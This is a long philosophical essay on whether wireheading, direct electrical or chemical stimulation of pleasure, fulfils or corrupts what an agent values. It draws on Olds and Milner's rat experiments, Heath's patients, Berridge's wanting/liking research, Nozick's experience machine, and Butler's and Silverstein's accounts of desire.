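# Wireheading and Values: Does Direct Stimulation of Pleasure Fulfil What an Agent Cares About or Corrupt It?

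## What wireheading is and what has to be judged

Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain, without the things that normally cause pleasure. Someone who enjoys dinner with friends gets that enjoyment from the food, the talk and the company, while a wirehead gets it from an electrode. People also use the word for other kinds of agent, where it means acting directly on whatever internal signal functions like an animal's reward system. On what can be called the fulfilment view, wireheading gives agents what they already valued, without the usual steps for getting it. On the corruption view, it leaves an agent's values unmet or replaces them with something else.

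Taylor (2012), in *Wireheading*, traces the name to Larry Niven's Known Space science fiction stories. One of them, a detective novella, appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 as "The Organleggers" and was later retitled "Death by Ecstasy", according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025). Its detective finds an old friend starved to death in an armchair, with a cord running from a cylinder in his skull to a wall socket. Niven calls such a person a "current addict" in the opening pages, which appear on AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* page, but "wirehead" became the usual term. The idea behind the fiction came from experiments on rats. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds noticed that one animal kept returning to the place where it had last received a shock. Olds and Milner (1954) then reported that electrical stimulation of the brain could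 reinforce behaviour, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*.

Addiction and starvation accompany the stimulation in Niven's story, but neither is part of the definition of wireheading. A wirehead fed by machines would not starve, and whether the stimulation is necessarily addictive is an empirical question.

### Electrodes, experience machines and drugs

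Discussions of wireheading often turn into discussions of the experience machine or drugs, but a verdict on either does not apply to wireheading without further argument.

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank, so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She does not know that she is in the tank, so the machine gives her many false beliefs along with a false world. An electrode in a pleasure centre makes the wirehead feel wonderful without doing either. She need not be wrong about anything, and may know that she is sitting in a chair with a wire in her head. An objection to being deceived therefore applies to the experience machine but not to the electrode.

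On the other hand, Nozick's machine can supply experiences of grief, effort, suspense and the look on a friend's face. A person who cares about having a rich inner life might accept it and still refuse the electrode, which would give her only a single feeling that isn't part of any story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes non-hedonists whose view would support her. They think that what matters is valuable consciousness, and that consciousness can be valuable for reasons other than its pleasantness.

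Drugs are harder to distinguish from wireheading, because heroin also acts directly on the brain. Reducing Suffering's *How likely is wireheading* applies the word to any faking of reward signals, whether by chemicals or electric current, and Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* describes a broader sense that includes cocaine, heroin, cigarettes and even gambling. ("Faking" already implies some disapproval, which is a reason to prefer the plainer definition.) A drug that only produced pleasure would be wireheading by other means, but actual drugs also affect the body and the rest of the user's life. The blogger Jeff Kaufman, in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012), suggests that people may discount the pleasure of drugs only because of those other effects, and that the happiness itself may not be an inferior kind. If he is right, horror at addiction is poor evidence about an implant without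 those effects. People also take drugs for reasons that have little to do with pleasure. Nozick remarked that some regard psychoactive drugs as small-scale experience machines, while others regard them as a way to reach a deeper reality.

### Values, reward and two theories of a good life

The dispute is about an agent's values, which here means what it cares about for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has a skiing trip planned. She has to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good when it falls. She valued skiing, or perhaps the fun of skiing, but not the snow itself. Much of the difficulty with wireheading starts from this uncertainty about whether an agent values an activity or the pleasure it brings.

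Reward is the internal signal that reinforces behaviour, such as the one that sends a rat back to press the lever again. Pleasure often comes with reward but need not. *Are wireheads happy?* raises the possibility that a wirehead would badly want to keep the circuit running without being happy at all. Philosophers use the word "pleasure" broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), it includes all joy and gladness, so the satisfaction of finishing a piece of work is as much a pleasure as a sweet taste.

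The handbook chapter *Hedonism* (2015) defines hedonism about well-being, roughly, as the theory that all and only positive experiences are good for you, and all and only negative ones are bad for you. It is a theory of what benefits people, whatever they want. Psychological hedonism is an old and similar-sounding claim about motivation, that human beings always act in pursuit of what they think will bring them the most pleasure. A hedonist about well-being can reject that claim and think that people pursue all sorts of things, but that only enjoyment is good for them.

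The main rival that matters for wireheading is desire theory, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Heathwood explains that on standard versions of the theory, a desire is satisfied as long as the desired thing comes about, even if the person feels nothing when it does. If a novelist wants to have written a good book, vividly hallucinating one does not satisfy the desire.

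### The two views at their strongest

Few people try to build the best case for the view that wireheading fulfils what an agent cares about, and *Wireheading Done Right* complains that the word itself tends to stop conversations. The case starts from the idea that joy is a large part of what people seek in company, music or absorbing work, and on reflection may be the only part they want for its own sake. Joy corresponds to some activity in the brain, and an electric current could produce the same activity as a symphony. It could also produce more of it, in a purer form and for longer. Kaufman, whose first reaction to the idea was negative, concludes that direct stimulation should if anything be better than the usual sources.

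The step about brain activity is open to doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pleasure may divide into several biological kinds, so an electrode that stimulates only one could miss the kind a person used to get from her friends. But a better electrode might solve this problem, so it is not an objection to the principle.

The corruption view starts from the idea that pleasures are about things, as a mother's gladness that her son has recovered is about her son. Nozick wrote of a happy man, deceived about his marriage and his work, that he does not merely want to take pleasure in these things: "he wants them to be so." If that is what he values, no feeling can supply it, because his want is satisfied only if his marriage and work really are as he believes. An electrode would give him the gladness but not the marriage or work he wants. If the current were strong enough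 to make him stop caring about his wife and his work, he would have no unmet wants. On the corruption view this is worse, because what he used to value is still missing and he has become someone who doesn't mind.

Supporters of the two views could agree on all the facts about the device and the brain and still disagree about whether the agent sought joy itself or whether joy was its response to getting something else it sought. The answer may differ between agents, and between the things a single agent cares about.

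### What she values, what is good for her, what ought to be done

Someone who asks whether a person should become a wirehead may be asking any of three questions. The first is what the person values, which is a question about her psychology. The second is what is good for her, which is a question about her well-being. Philosophers distinguish well-being from moral value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good even if it is an open question whether giving it is good for the giver. The third question is what ought to be done, which also depends on other people's claims, consent, and the limits of what anyone may do to anyone else.

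The answers can differ even where we would expect them to match. Heathwood discusses a case of Derek Parfit's in which a man meets a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease, strongly wants him to be cured, and never hears of him again. The stranger recovers, as the man wanted, but Parfit found it implausible that this made the man's own life go better. Some desire theorists accept that it did. Most people would probably side with Parfit, and would then have to accept that meeting an agent's values is different from benefiting the agent.

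Kaufman's example shows how a judgement about what may be done to people can be mistaken for a judgement about what is good for them. He imagines a society in which most people have themselves wired at thirty, after saving for fifteen years, and a few holdouts refuse. If happiness is what matters, a government programme to wire the holdouts by force seems right, perhaps even obligatory. Kaufman finds the idea repellent, which makes him wonder whether preferences matter, when he had thought happiness did. But he is repelled by the treatment of people who have refused, and that would be just as repellent if the implant were the best thing that could ever happen to them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Even a highly élitist theory is compatible with a strict ban on interfering in other people's lives.

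Kaufman's inference also requires the premise that we ought to produce as much of what is good for people as possible, whether or not they consent. Some utilitarians accept a premise like this, and for them the forced wiring counts against hedonism. For anyone who rejects the premise, the forced wiring is evidence about coercion rather than hedonism.

### Mara's case

An invented case helps keep these questions apart. Mara is 45 and cares about her own pleasure, her friendships and understanding the world. A clinic offers her a "bliss implant", which is safe and permanent and will give her intense pleasure that never fades. Machines will maintain her body. She will not believe she is somewhere else, but she will have no attention to spare for her friends or for learning anything.

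In a second version of the case, the clinic offers Mara a milder device, the mood implant. It raises her mood but leaves her projects and abilities intact, so she still sees her friends and tries to understand things. Taylor quotes the Dalai Lama as saying in 2005 that he would be the first patient for a similar device, a riskless electrode that freed him of negative emotions, as long as it didn't impair his intelligence and critical mind.

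Both devices produce pleasure by acting directly on the brain, so both are wireheading. A person who objects to producing pleasure this way has to object to both. If she objects only to the bliss implant, her objection is mainly to what Mara would lose, rather than to how the pleasure is produced.

The description of Mara deliberately leaves open whether she cares about her friendships and her understanding for their own sake or for the joy they bring. If she cares about them for the joy, the bliss implant may give her everything she values; otherwise, it gives her abundant joy but leaves her other two values unfulfilled.

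Mara's friends also stand to lose her. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, discusses the same difficulty in Nozick's case. Plugging in may be morally wrong because of what it does to loved ones, and readers who sense this may mistake it for a sense that plugging in would be bad for the person who does it. According to Bramble, most commentators think we can still judge well-being alone. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* recommends imagining that you are the last person alive and so have no duties to anyone. That goes too far for Mara, because it would also remove her friendships, which are among the things she cares about. It is better to suppose that her friends have accepted whatever she decides and will be all right, and then to ask about Mara alone.

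Anyone judging Mara's case should take the questions in a certain order, because an early answer can make a later question pointless. The first question is whether the current gives her pleasure or only a craving for more current. If it gives only craving, the bliss implant has nothing to recommend it, and the other questions don't need answering. If it gives pleasure, the next question is whether she values feelings or what the feelings are about. Her reaction to the experience machine is evidence on this, though it is hard to know how much weight to give it until the question itself is clear. The implant may also change what she wants, so that she judges it one way beforehand and the opposite way afterwards. Until the judge decides which verdict counts, there is no definite set of values to weigh against one another.

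All of that concerns what Mara values. Whether pleasure would be good for her regardless of what she values should wait until afterwards, because a hedonist who has already answered yes will be tempted to assume that Mara values pleasure too. What anyone ought to do about the clinic's offer depends on these answers and on other people's claims. The most general doubt, whether there is any fact about what Mara really values or only the attitudes that different judges bring to her, should also wait. A judge who starts there cannot yet tell which disagreements about Mara come from missing information and which would remain even if the judges had all of it.

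## Does the stimulation give pleasure or only craving?

On the fulfilment view, a wirehead gets the pleasure she valued, which is true only if the stimulation feels good to her. People sometimes work hard for things they don't much enjoy, as some smokers do for cigarettes. Yet for decades, most people who wrote about brain stimulation assumed that it gave pleasure, because animals and patients with electrodes in certain places worked so hard for more current. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, thinks that most of the famous electrodes produced a strong craving and little or no pleasure. If he is right, even a person who valued only pleasure would get very little of it from one of them.

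### What the rats did

Olds and Milner used only 15 rats in their 1954 experiment. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, they fixed an electrode in each rat's brain, at sites that varied between animals, and let the rats recover for three days. Each rat then went into a box with a lever that sent between half a volt and five volts to the electrode. On each day of testing, the lever worked for three hours and was switched off for thirty minutes. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that Olds and Milner scored each rat by the percentage of 30-second intervals in which it pressed the lever at least once.

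The results depended heavily on where the electrodes were. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus, responded in 75 to 92 per cent of the intervals while the lever delivered current and in 6 to 21 per cent while it did not. The current made almost no difference in the hippocampus and the caudate nucleus. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, part of the hearing pathway, never responded while the lever delivered current but responded in 21 to 31 per cent of the intervals while it did not, which suggests that they disliked the current.

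Olds and Milner were careful to define reward by behaviour rather than feelings. They called certain places in the brain rewarding "in the sense that the experimental animal will stimulate itself" there often and for long periods. They did think that the current controlled the septal rats' behaviour to an extreme degree, possibly more than any reward previously used on animals. But the first press report, in 1954, announced the discovery of a "pleasure area" in the brain, as Shizgal notes in *On the neural computation of utility*. Olds himself soon adopted this language, titling a 1956 magazine article "Pleasure centers in the brain".

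Popular retellings often mix up the 1954 experiment with later ones. Macmillan's textbook caption *Olds and Milner experiment* describes rats pressing thousands of times an hour for current to the hypothalamus. But the hypothalamus is not among the sites SimpleStudy lists for 1954, and that year's scores are shares of time, not numbers of presses. A rat that scored 92 per cent might have pressed as few as 110 times an hour. Another Macmillan caption, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, cites Olds's 1956 article for rats that pressed up to 5,000 times an hour for 24 hours without rest.

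Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that rats' pressing rates varied with the electrode's site, from about 200 presses an hour at the front of the forebrain to about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus and as many as 7,000 in one part of the midbrain. Without any current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then carried on at the same rate. Rats with septal electrodes were easier to satisfy. One of them pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for an hour or the whole day.

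Taylor repeats the story that rats press the lever until they starve. Shizgal describes the research behind it, in which rats had one chance a day to eat and gave it up to keep working for strong stimulation of the hypothalamus. A rat that did this every day would eventually starve, but only because the experimenters had limited its food to that one period. Olds and Milner's rats ate normally whenever they were out of the box.

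Even without the exaggerations, the rats were clearly seeking the current. Olds tested whether an animal in a small box might just be repeating a movement by putting a pedal at the end of a maze. Over four days, the rats' average time on the first run of the day, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds to 12. In another test, well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach a pedal, and endured far more pain than rats would for food after 24 hours without eating. Olds thought his results favoured the old hedonistic idea that animals act to gain pleasure as well as to avoid pain.

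Pressing a lever, running and crossing a grid all measure how much effort a rat will make to get the current, but not what the rat feels when the current arrives. Shizgal suggests that the electrode injects a signal into the system that computes how much things are worth, so the rat treats the lever as a source of something valuable but can't tell what it is. He thinks an animal may experience this signal as pleasure, but the signal can also guide its actions without awareness.

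### How wanting comes apart from liking

Testing for pleasure requires a sign of it that doesn't depend on effort. Berridge used facial expressions. Newborn babies stick out their tongues and lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and gape, wrinkle their noses and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2011) reports that apes, monkeys, rats and mice make many of the same faces. An experimenter can put sugar solution straight into a rat's mouth, so that the rat does nothing to get it, and see from its face how it reacts to having the sugar.

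Berridge calls this reaction 'liking', in quotation marks because the reaction might occur without conscious pleasure. He uses 'wanting' for the pull that makes a thing attractive and worth pursuing. In ordinary life the two usually go together, so people rarely need to distinguish them.

Berridge and Kringelbach report that specifically raising or lowering dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, always changes how much an animal wants a reward but often has no effect on how much it likes it. According to the review in *On the physiology of jouissance*, interfering with dopamine did not change rats' facial reactions to sugar. If dopamine were the brain's source of pleasure, as many neuroscientists used to think, a rat without working dopamine should stop enjoying sugar.

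People's own reports also suggest that dopamine increases craving more than pleasure. Berridge's later review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that causes surges of dopamine in the brain, does not raise ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. Amphetamine also causes dopamine surges, and their size is a poor predictor of how much people say they like the drug but a much better predictor of how much more of it they say they want.

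Stimulating some very small areas of the brain does increase liking. Berridge's group found these "hedonic hotspots" by injecting tiny drops of drugs into rats' brains and letting the rats taste something sweet. In a hotspot, drugs that act on opioid receptors, as morphine does, made the rats lick their lips more. The same drop just outside a hotspot had no such effect. A hotspot is about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and would be about a cubic centimetre in a person if it scaled with the brain. There is one in the nucleus accumbens, near the bottom front of the brain, another further back in the ventral pallidum, and at least one more in the brainstem.

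The hotspots work as a group. Stimulating one activates the others, and suppressing opioid signals in one prevents stimulation of another from increasing liking. Damage to the ventral pallidum hotspot has a more drastic effect, making rats react to sugar as if it were bitter. Human cases are rare, but Berridge and Kringelbach describe a man whose drug overdose damaged this region on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he was depressed, got no pleasure from alcohol, and no longer craved drugs.

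Berridge also applied the face test to electrodes. Current at the sites that rats will work to stimulate often makes them eat as well, even when they didn't turn it on themselves. In an experiment that he and a colleague published in 1991, electrodes that made rats eat more voraciously did not make them show more liking for the food. If the current had been driving the hotspots, the rats should have shown more liking, so this is good evidence that it was acting mainly on wanting. It isn't conclusive, because the current might have felt good in a way unrelated to taste.

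### What the patients felt

Patients can describe what they feel, although doctors often recorded what they said in little detail. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into the brains of severely ill psychiatric patients in 1950. Taylor quotes one of them, a depressed woman, telling Heath during septal stimulation that he must be "hitting some goody place". Her remark is hard to read as a report of craving, though Taylor took the story from a popular book, not a medical record.

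The physiologist José Delgado's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes another of Heath's patients, a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator with several buttons for 17 weeks. A counter recorded how often he used each button, and he used a septal one most. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were approaching an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him another reason to press it. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath concluded from two cases that patients will stimulate parts of the brain at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

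Heath's most famous patient is a young gay man known as B-19, whom he was trying to make heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* reports that the man was in police custody when he agreed to take part. B-19 stimulated his septal area 1,200 times in one three-hour session, about once every nine seconds, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. (Taylor mentions a depressed man who pressed 1,500 times an hour, which is probably B-19's 1,500 total turned into a rate.) B-19 protested whenever Heath's team took the device away. Heath wrote that he reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal.

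B-19 is a weak example for either side of this question. Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that he felt much pleasure, since Heath never quotes him as saying that the current felt nice. It made him want sex and want to press the button again, but it never gave him an orgasm or served as a substitute for sex. On the other hand, Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, list euphoria and relaxation among the states he reported, and one would not expect pure craving to be relaxing. But that is the doctors' summary, and they had a reason to find pleasure because they planned to use it to change his sexuality.

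The case closest to the fictional wirehead appeared in the journal *Pain* in 1986. Surgeons had placed an electrode in a woman's thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and gave her a control to use at home. She stimulated herself all day at nearly full power, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. The science writer Lone Frank, in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, attributes this to how good the stimulation felt. But in the original description, which Berridge and Kringelbach quote, the woman reported erotic sensations mixed with "an undercurrent of anxiety", extreme thirst, and waves of heat and cold. Erotic sensations are usually pleasant, so we can't conclude that she felt no pleasure, but the pleasure she described seems far too small to account for what she did.

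More recent patients have had deep brain stimulation, in which a battery under the skin sends regular pulses to the brain and the patient usually has no button to press. Frank's article describes a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, whose electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens. After his battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of ten at each one. He rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8 at one volt, and 3 and 6 at two volts. At four volts his happiness was 10 and his anxiety had gone. He smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At five volts he called it "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

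They settled on three volts, which left him at about a normal level. The next day he felt fine, but he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the weeks ahead. Synofzik refused. In the 2012 paper "How Happy Is Too Happy?", he, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins argued that raising someone's happiness in this way is not necessarily wrong, but that there was too little evidence of benefit to justify it.

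This man is better evidence for pleasure than B-19 because he rated how he felt, so nobody had to infer it from how often he pressed a button. Some of the improvement was surely relief from anxiety, but it can't all have been, since at five volts the anxiety came back and he still called the feeling fantastic. His request for more is harder to interpret. He may have remembered the previous day's pleasure and sensibly wanted to feel it again, or the current may have left him craving more current. The position of the electrodes doesn't show which, because the nucleus accumbens contains a hotspot and is also one of the main places where the brain releases dopamine.

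In a review published the year before Synofzik's paper, Berridge and Kringelbach thought that most of the recent cases also failed to show real pleasure. One of their examples is a man with Parkinson's disease who laughed when doctors stimulated his subthalamic nucleus. He was amused at first, but the continued laughter became unpleasant and he asked them to stop it. A woman with an electrode in the same area slept three or four hours a night, fell in love with two neurologists and went on clothes-buying binges. She also became tense, hostile and convinced that her sons were plotting against her. Other reports give stronger evidence of pleasure. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes smiling and euphoria in a patient during stimulation near the nucleus accumbens.

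Relief is also easy to mistake for pleasure. The neurologist Helen Mayberg stimulates a different area, near the base of the brain, in people with severe depression that no other treatment has helped. Her first patient described a sudden great calm, like going outside after a long winter and seeing the first shoots. Mayberg told Frank that her patients know she has only removed something that was troubling them and has not given them anything. Removing it is a large benefit to someone who is depressed, but a person who was already content would have nothing for the stimulation to remove.

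### Scott Alexander's question

The blogger Scott Alexander brought this research into the debate about wireheading in his essay *Are wireheads happy?* He wrote that after eating one Pringle he badly wants another, although Pringles are nowhere near his favourite food. He also loved every moment he spent writing a novel, but never got past the second chapter because he couldn't make himself sit down to write. If wanting and liking can separate that easily in a healthy brain, there is little reason to expect electrical stimulation to produce both together.

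Alexander saw that this also causes trouble for the way economists read preferences from choices. They might say that a man who works long hours to buy an iPhone, and hardly sees his family, has shown that he prefers the iPhone. But he may enjoy his family more and simply feel less drawn to them at the moment of choosing. A wirehead who refuses to be unplugged is a more extreme version of this man. Her refusal shows that the current has a strong pull on her, which is something that the fulfilment view and the corruption view can both accept. (Whether it counts against hedonism that people want things other than pleasure is a separate matter.)

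A better device could still act on liking. Alexander allows for this in his essay, where he remarks that a life with too much liking would differ from wireheading only in where the probe goes. Berridge and Kringelbach also say they are not ruling out future pleasure electrodes. In their experiments, a drop of the right drug in the right cubic millimetre makes sugar more pleasant to a rat, or at least makes the rat behave as if it were, so a pleasure device would have something in the brain to act on. Taylor reports that Heath once fed acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, into a patient's septal area through a tube, and that the patient described intense pleasure and had orgasms lasting half an hour. That story comes from the same popular book as the "goody place", but if it is even roughly accurate, direct action on a human brain has already produced a great deal of pleasure.

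Building such a device would be difficult. An electrode excites whatever cells are near its tip, and Olds found that in part of the hypothalamus the punishing areas are mixed in with the rewarding ones. The device would also have to get several hotspots working together. These look like engineering problems, and NeuWrite West notes that researchers can now use optogenetics to control particular types of neuron with light.

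A more serious doubt is whether stimulating a hotspot can produce bliss in an animal with nothing to enjoy. Berridge and Kringelbach think of pleasure as a "gloss" that the brain adds to a sensation, and the hotspot experiments showed only that stimulation made rats like something more while they were tasting it. Of the two devices the clinic offers Mara, the mood implant fits this research better, because she would go on seeing her friends and the implant could make their company more enjoyable. The bliss implant would work only if pleasure could occur by itself, in large amounts and without fading. That may be possible, since Berridge and Kringelbach believe that a general sense of well-being can exist apart from any particular sensation, but their experiments have not shown it.

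The science therefore gives us good reason to refuse the kind of electrode Olds used and to be suspicious of Heath's, but no reason to think that wireheading can never give pleasure.

### Telling the two apart in Mara's case

Mara's case was set up so that the implant gives her intense pleasure. A judge dealing with a real clinic would have only the clinic's word for this and would need a way to check it. The patient's protests when the current stops and the number of times she asks for more wouldn't help, because someone who enjoyed the current and someone who only craved it would both protest and ask for more.

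It would be better to ask a patient what the stimulation feels like now, without asking whether she wants it to continue. If she talks about how she feels, that is some evidence of pleasure. If she keeps talking about the next setting, or something else she suddenly has to have, that looks more like craving. A person who was enjoying the stimulation would be more likely to settle down, but the woman in the 1986 case was thirsty and anxious, and the patient with narcolepsy always felt close to something that never came.

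The questions work best if Mara doesn't know when the current is on. Mayberg's first patient had been told to expect nothing in particular, and she noticed nothing at the first several settings. Then she asked whether the team was doing something to her, and described a feeling of calm. The calm went away when they turned the current off. A clinic could test Mara the same way, sometimes only pretending to change the setting to see whether she reports pleasure anyway.

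Her response to other pleasures would also help show whether the device acts on liking or wanting. If it acts on liking, a strawberry should taste better to her at a low setting, or a friend's joke seem funnier. If it acts on wanting, she might eat a whole bowl of strawberries without rating them any higher than usual. The clinic could also give her a drug that blocks dopamine for a few hours. On Berridge's account, her demand for the current should then fall, but her rating of how it feels should stay about the same if the pleasure was real.

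Facial expressions are a less reliable sign of pleasure in people than in rats. The man with Parkinson's disease was still laughing when he asked his doctors to make it stop. Berridge and Kringelbach also mention children born with almost no cerebral cortex who smile and giggle when adults play with them, though it is uncertain how much they consciously feel. This matters particularly for the bliss implant, because at full strength it would leave Mara no attention for questions, and a judge would have little evidence besides her smile.

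For that reason, the clinic should test the bliss implant at lower settings, and briefly at full strength, before making it permanent. Mara could describe each full-strength period once the current was off and she had her attention back. Her memory might be faulty, and she might still crave the current, so her description should count for more if it agrees with what she said at the lower settings. The mood implant is much easier to check because she could wear it for a year and answer questions every day.

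## Does the agent value feelings or what the feelings are about?

Suppose the clinic's tests go well, and the bliss implant gives Mara real pleasure, not just a craving for more current. Whether it also gives her what she values depends on whether she cared about her friends and about understanding things for their own sake or only for the pleasure they gave her.

### The argument from approval

Some people who would welcome wireheading argue that Mara is mistaken if she thinks she values anything except feelings. If they asked how she knows that she values understanding, she could say that the idea of it attracts her, that she enjoys the work, and that she is delighted when something finally makes sense. These are all feelings of approval, and if she looks for a separate "value" behind them, she may not find one. The bliss implant would produce the same approval more directly and in far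 greater amounts, so they conclude that she has no grounds for thinking anything would be missing.

Disappointment seems to support the view that people value feelings rather than what the feelings are about. A woman who looks forward to a trip for months and then feels nothing when she gets there usually decides that she was wrong about what she would enjoy, not that she values travel for its own sake, and next year she stays at home. People are also poor at explaining their own motives and often invent respectable ones. Mara's sincere belief that she cares about the truth itself may be one of these inventions.

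Asking Mara for evidence is fair, but the conclusion doesn't follow. People learn about the weather through their eyes and skin, but they are still learning about the weather. Similarly, Mara may learn what she values through her feelings without valuing the feelings themselves. Approval is also approval of something. If she approves of discovering things, making her feel more approval does not give her more discoveries.

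Suppose that your friend is slipping over the edge of a cliff and you are close enough to pull her back. Someone offers to alter your brain instead, so that she falls but you believe you saved her and feel just as relieved. If you wanted only relief, this would be as good as a rescue and take less effort. Most people would surely think it was no rescue at all. Your friend's preference isn't evidence of what you value, because she would want you to pull her back either way. A similar example about food, in which you choose between eating a meal and having your brain altered so that you feel full, is less convincing. Even a person who valued only pleasure would choose the meal, because starving would end all their pleasures.

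A defender of the argument could answer that you refuse the offer because the thought of your friend falling horrifies you now, so a feeling still decides the matter. That may be true, but a feeling about a future event is different from a future feeling. Suppose you had to press one of two buttons. Each makes a rabbit disappear and then erases your memory of pressing it, but one kills the rabbit painlessly and the other kills it painfully. You would feel the same afterwards whichever you pressed, yet you would probably have no trouble choosing. Your present feelings may well cause the choice, but you can't be choosing between future feelings, because they don't differ. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew a similar distinction in a passage that a reader quotes beneath Luke Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011). Moore thought that the idea of a thing can please us now, and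 so make us want it, even when we aren't thinking of any pleasure it will bring.

You might choose the painless button only to avoid a second of guilt before you forget, but you would feel guilty about the painful button only if you minded what happened to the rabbit. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, gives a similar reply to the objection that people refuse the experience machine only because they would be distressed just before plugging in. He argues that anyone who would feel this distress already wants more than artificial experiences.

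Another reply is to accept that approval is the only guide to what Mara values and apply this to the implant. She approves of discovery and of her friends, but suppose she does not approve of having a surgeon make her approve of everything. A defender of wireheading who uses her reactions as evidence that she values good feelings must also count her reaction to the implant as evidence.

The fulfilment side has two answers to this. One is that Mara will approve of the implant completely once it is running, which raises the separate problem of whether her verdict before or after the change should count. The other is that the reply doesn't persuade people who like the idea, some of whom say they would accept at once. This second answer seems right to me only in a limited sense, because it allows that wireheading could fulfil some people's values but gives no reason to think Mara is one of them.

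The point about disappointment is also weaker than it looks. Consider a severely depressed man whose daughter recovers from a dangerous illness. He feels nothing at the news, but he doesn't conclude that her recovery wasn't worth wanting. He is more likely to think that something is wrong with him. Unlike the traveller, he wanted something he could get without feeling anything. Disappointment can therefore help Mara work out which of her values are about feelings. If she would give up reading as soon as it stopped being fun, she probably valued the fun, but she might want to keep her friends even if seeing them stopped being fun.

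### Where desires come from

Silverstein supports the fulfilment side with a different argument. He accepts that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, but argues that pleasure, which he prefers to call "happiness", produced these other concerns.

Silverstein takes his psychological account from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, who hold that people come to want whatever has made them happy in the past. In his example, someone starts studying philosophy because she enjoys it, and the enjoyment strengthens her desire until she wants to study it for its own sake. She would then carry on for a while even if it stopped making her happy, but repeated unpleasant experiences would eventually wear the desire away. John Stuart Mill had noticed the same thing about money, which is useful only for what it buys, though some people come to want it more than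 anything they could buy with it.

Silverstein combines this with Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own happiness tend to miss it. If so, we learn from experience to want friendship or independence more than happiness itself. We also learn to want contact with reality, because being deceived usually ends badly. Silverstein concludes that even the desire to stay off the experience machine can be traced back to happiness.

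Even if all of this is correct, it describes what caused Mara's desires, not what she desires. Brandt makes this distinction in a passage that Silverstein quotes in a note, saying that what we want may be a piece of knowledge or an improvement in our children's lives, even though past pleasure made us want it. Silverstein does not dispute this, because he is defending a theory of what is good for people, not of what they value. But his account explains how people come to want things other than pleasure for their own sake, so anyone who uses it to show that Mara values only pleasure has to deny what it explains.

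The desire for pleasure also has an origin: it evolved because animals that enjoyed food and sex left more offspring. If the origin of a desire revealed its true object, the desire for pleasure would really be a desire to spread genes. Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes about suffering in humans and other animals, accepts this history but says he does not care at all about spreading his genes. Silverstein could reply that people experience pleasure and want it, whereas most never think about their genes. That is a good reason to count pleasure among the things people value, but not to exclude the other things, since people want those too.

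It is also doubtful that pleasure produces all our desires. Muehlhauser describes an experiment on rats that had never been short of salt, and so had never found a very salty solution pleasant. When the researchers first deprived them of salt and gave them the solution, the rats' brains showed the activity that goes with wanting it, which past enjoyment can't have caused. Silverstein allows for such cases, since he says happiness need only be a large part of the explanation, but that isn't enough to support the claim that every desire leads back to pleasure.

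### Butler's stone

In Silverstein's account, pleasure comes first and desire follows. The eighteenth-century clergyman Joseph Butler argued that the order is often the reverse. In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, he says that everyone has a general desire for happiness, which he calls self-love, and many particular desires for things outside the mind, such as food, honour or another person's good. He thinks getting these things pleases us because we already had some appetite for them. Without an appetite for one thing over another, he says, we would get no delight "from eating food more than from swallowing a stone".

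Butler expected the objection that helping a friend is a kind of self-love, because the pleasure of helping is the helper's own. He replied that if we talk this way, every action comes from self-love, and we would need new words for the obvious difference between a man who calculates his own advantage and one who knowingly ruins himself to save a friend or take revenge on an enemy. Both do what they are inclined to do, but only the first is inclined towards his own happiness.

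Butler also thought that someone who cared only about being happy could not be happy, since he would have nothing to enjoy. Wireheading is an awkward case for this claim. Synofzik's patient felt wonderful when the voltage went up, although he hadn't just got something he wanted, unless we count relief from his anxiety. Newborn babies also seem to like sugar the first time they taste it. So some pleasures probably don't depend on a desire for something else, and Butler's claim fits the pleasure of a friend's success much better than the pleasure of sweetness or an electric current.

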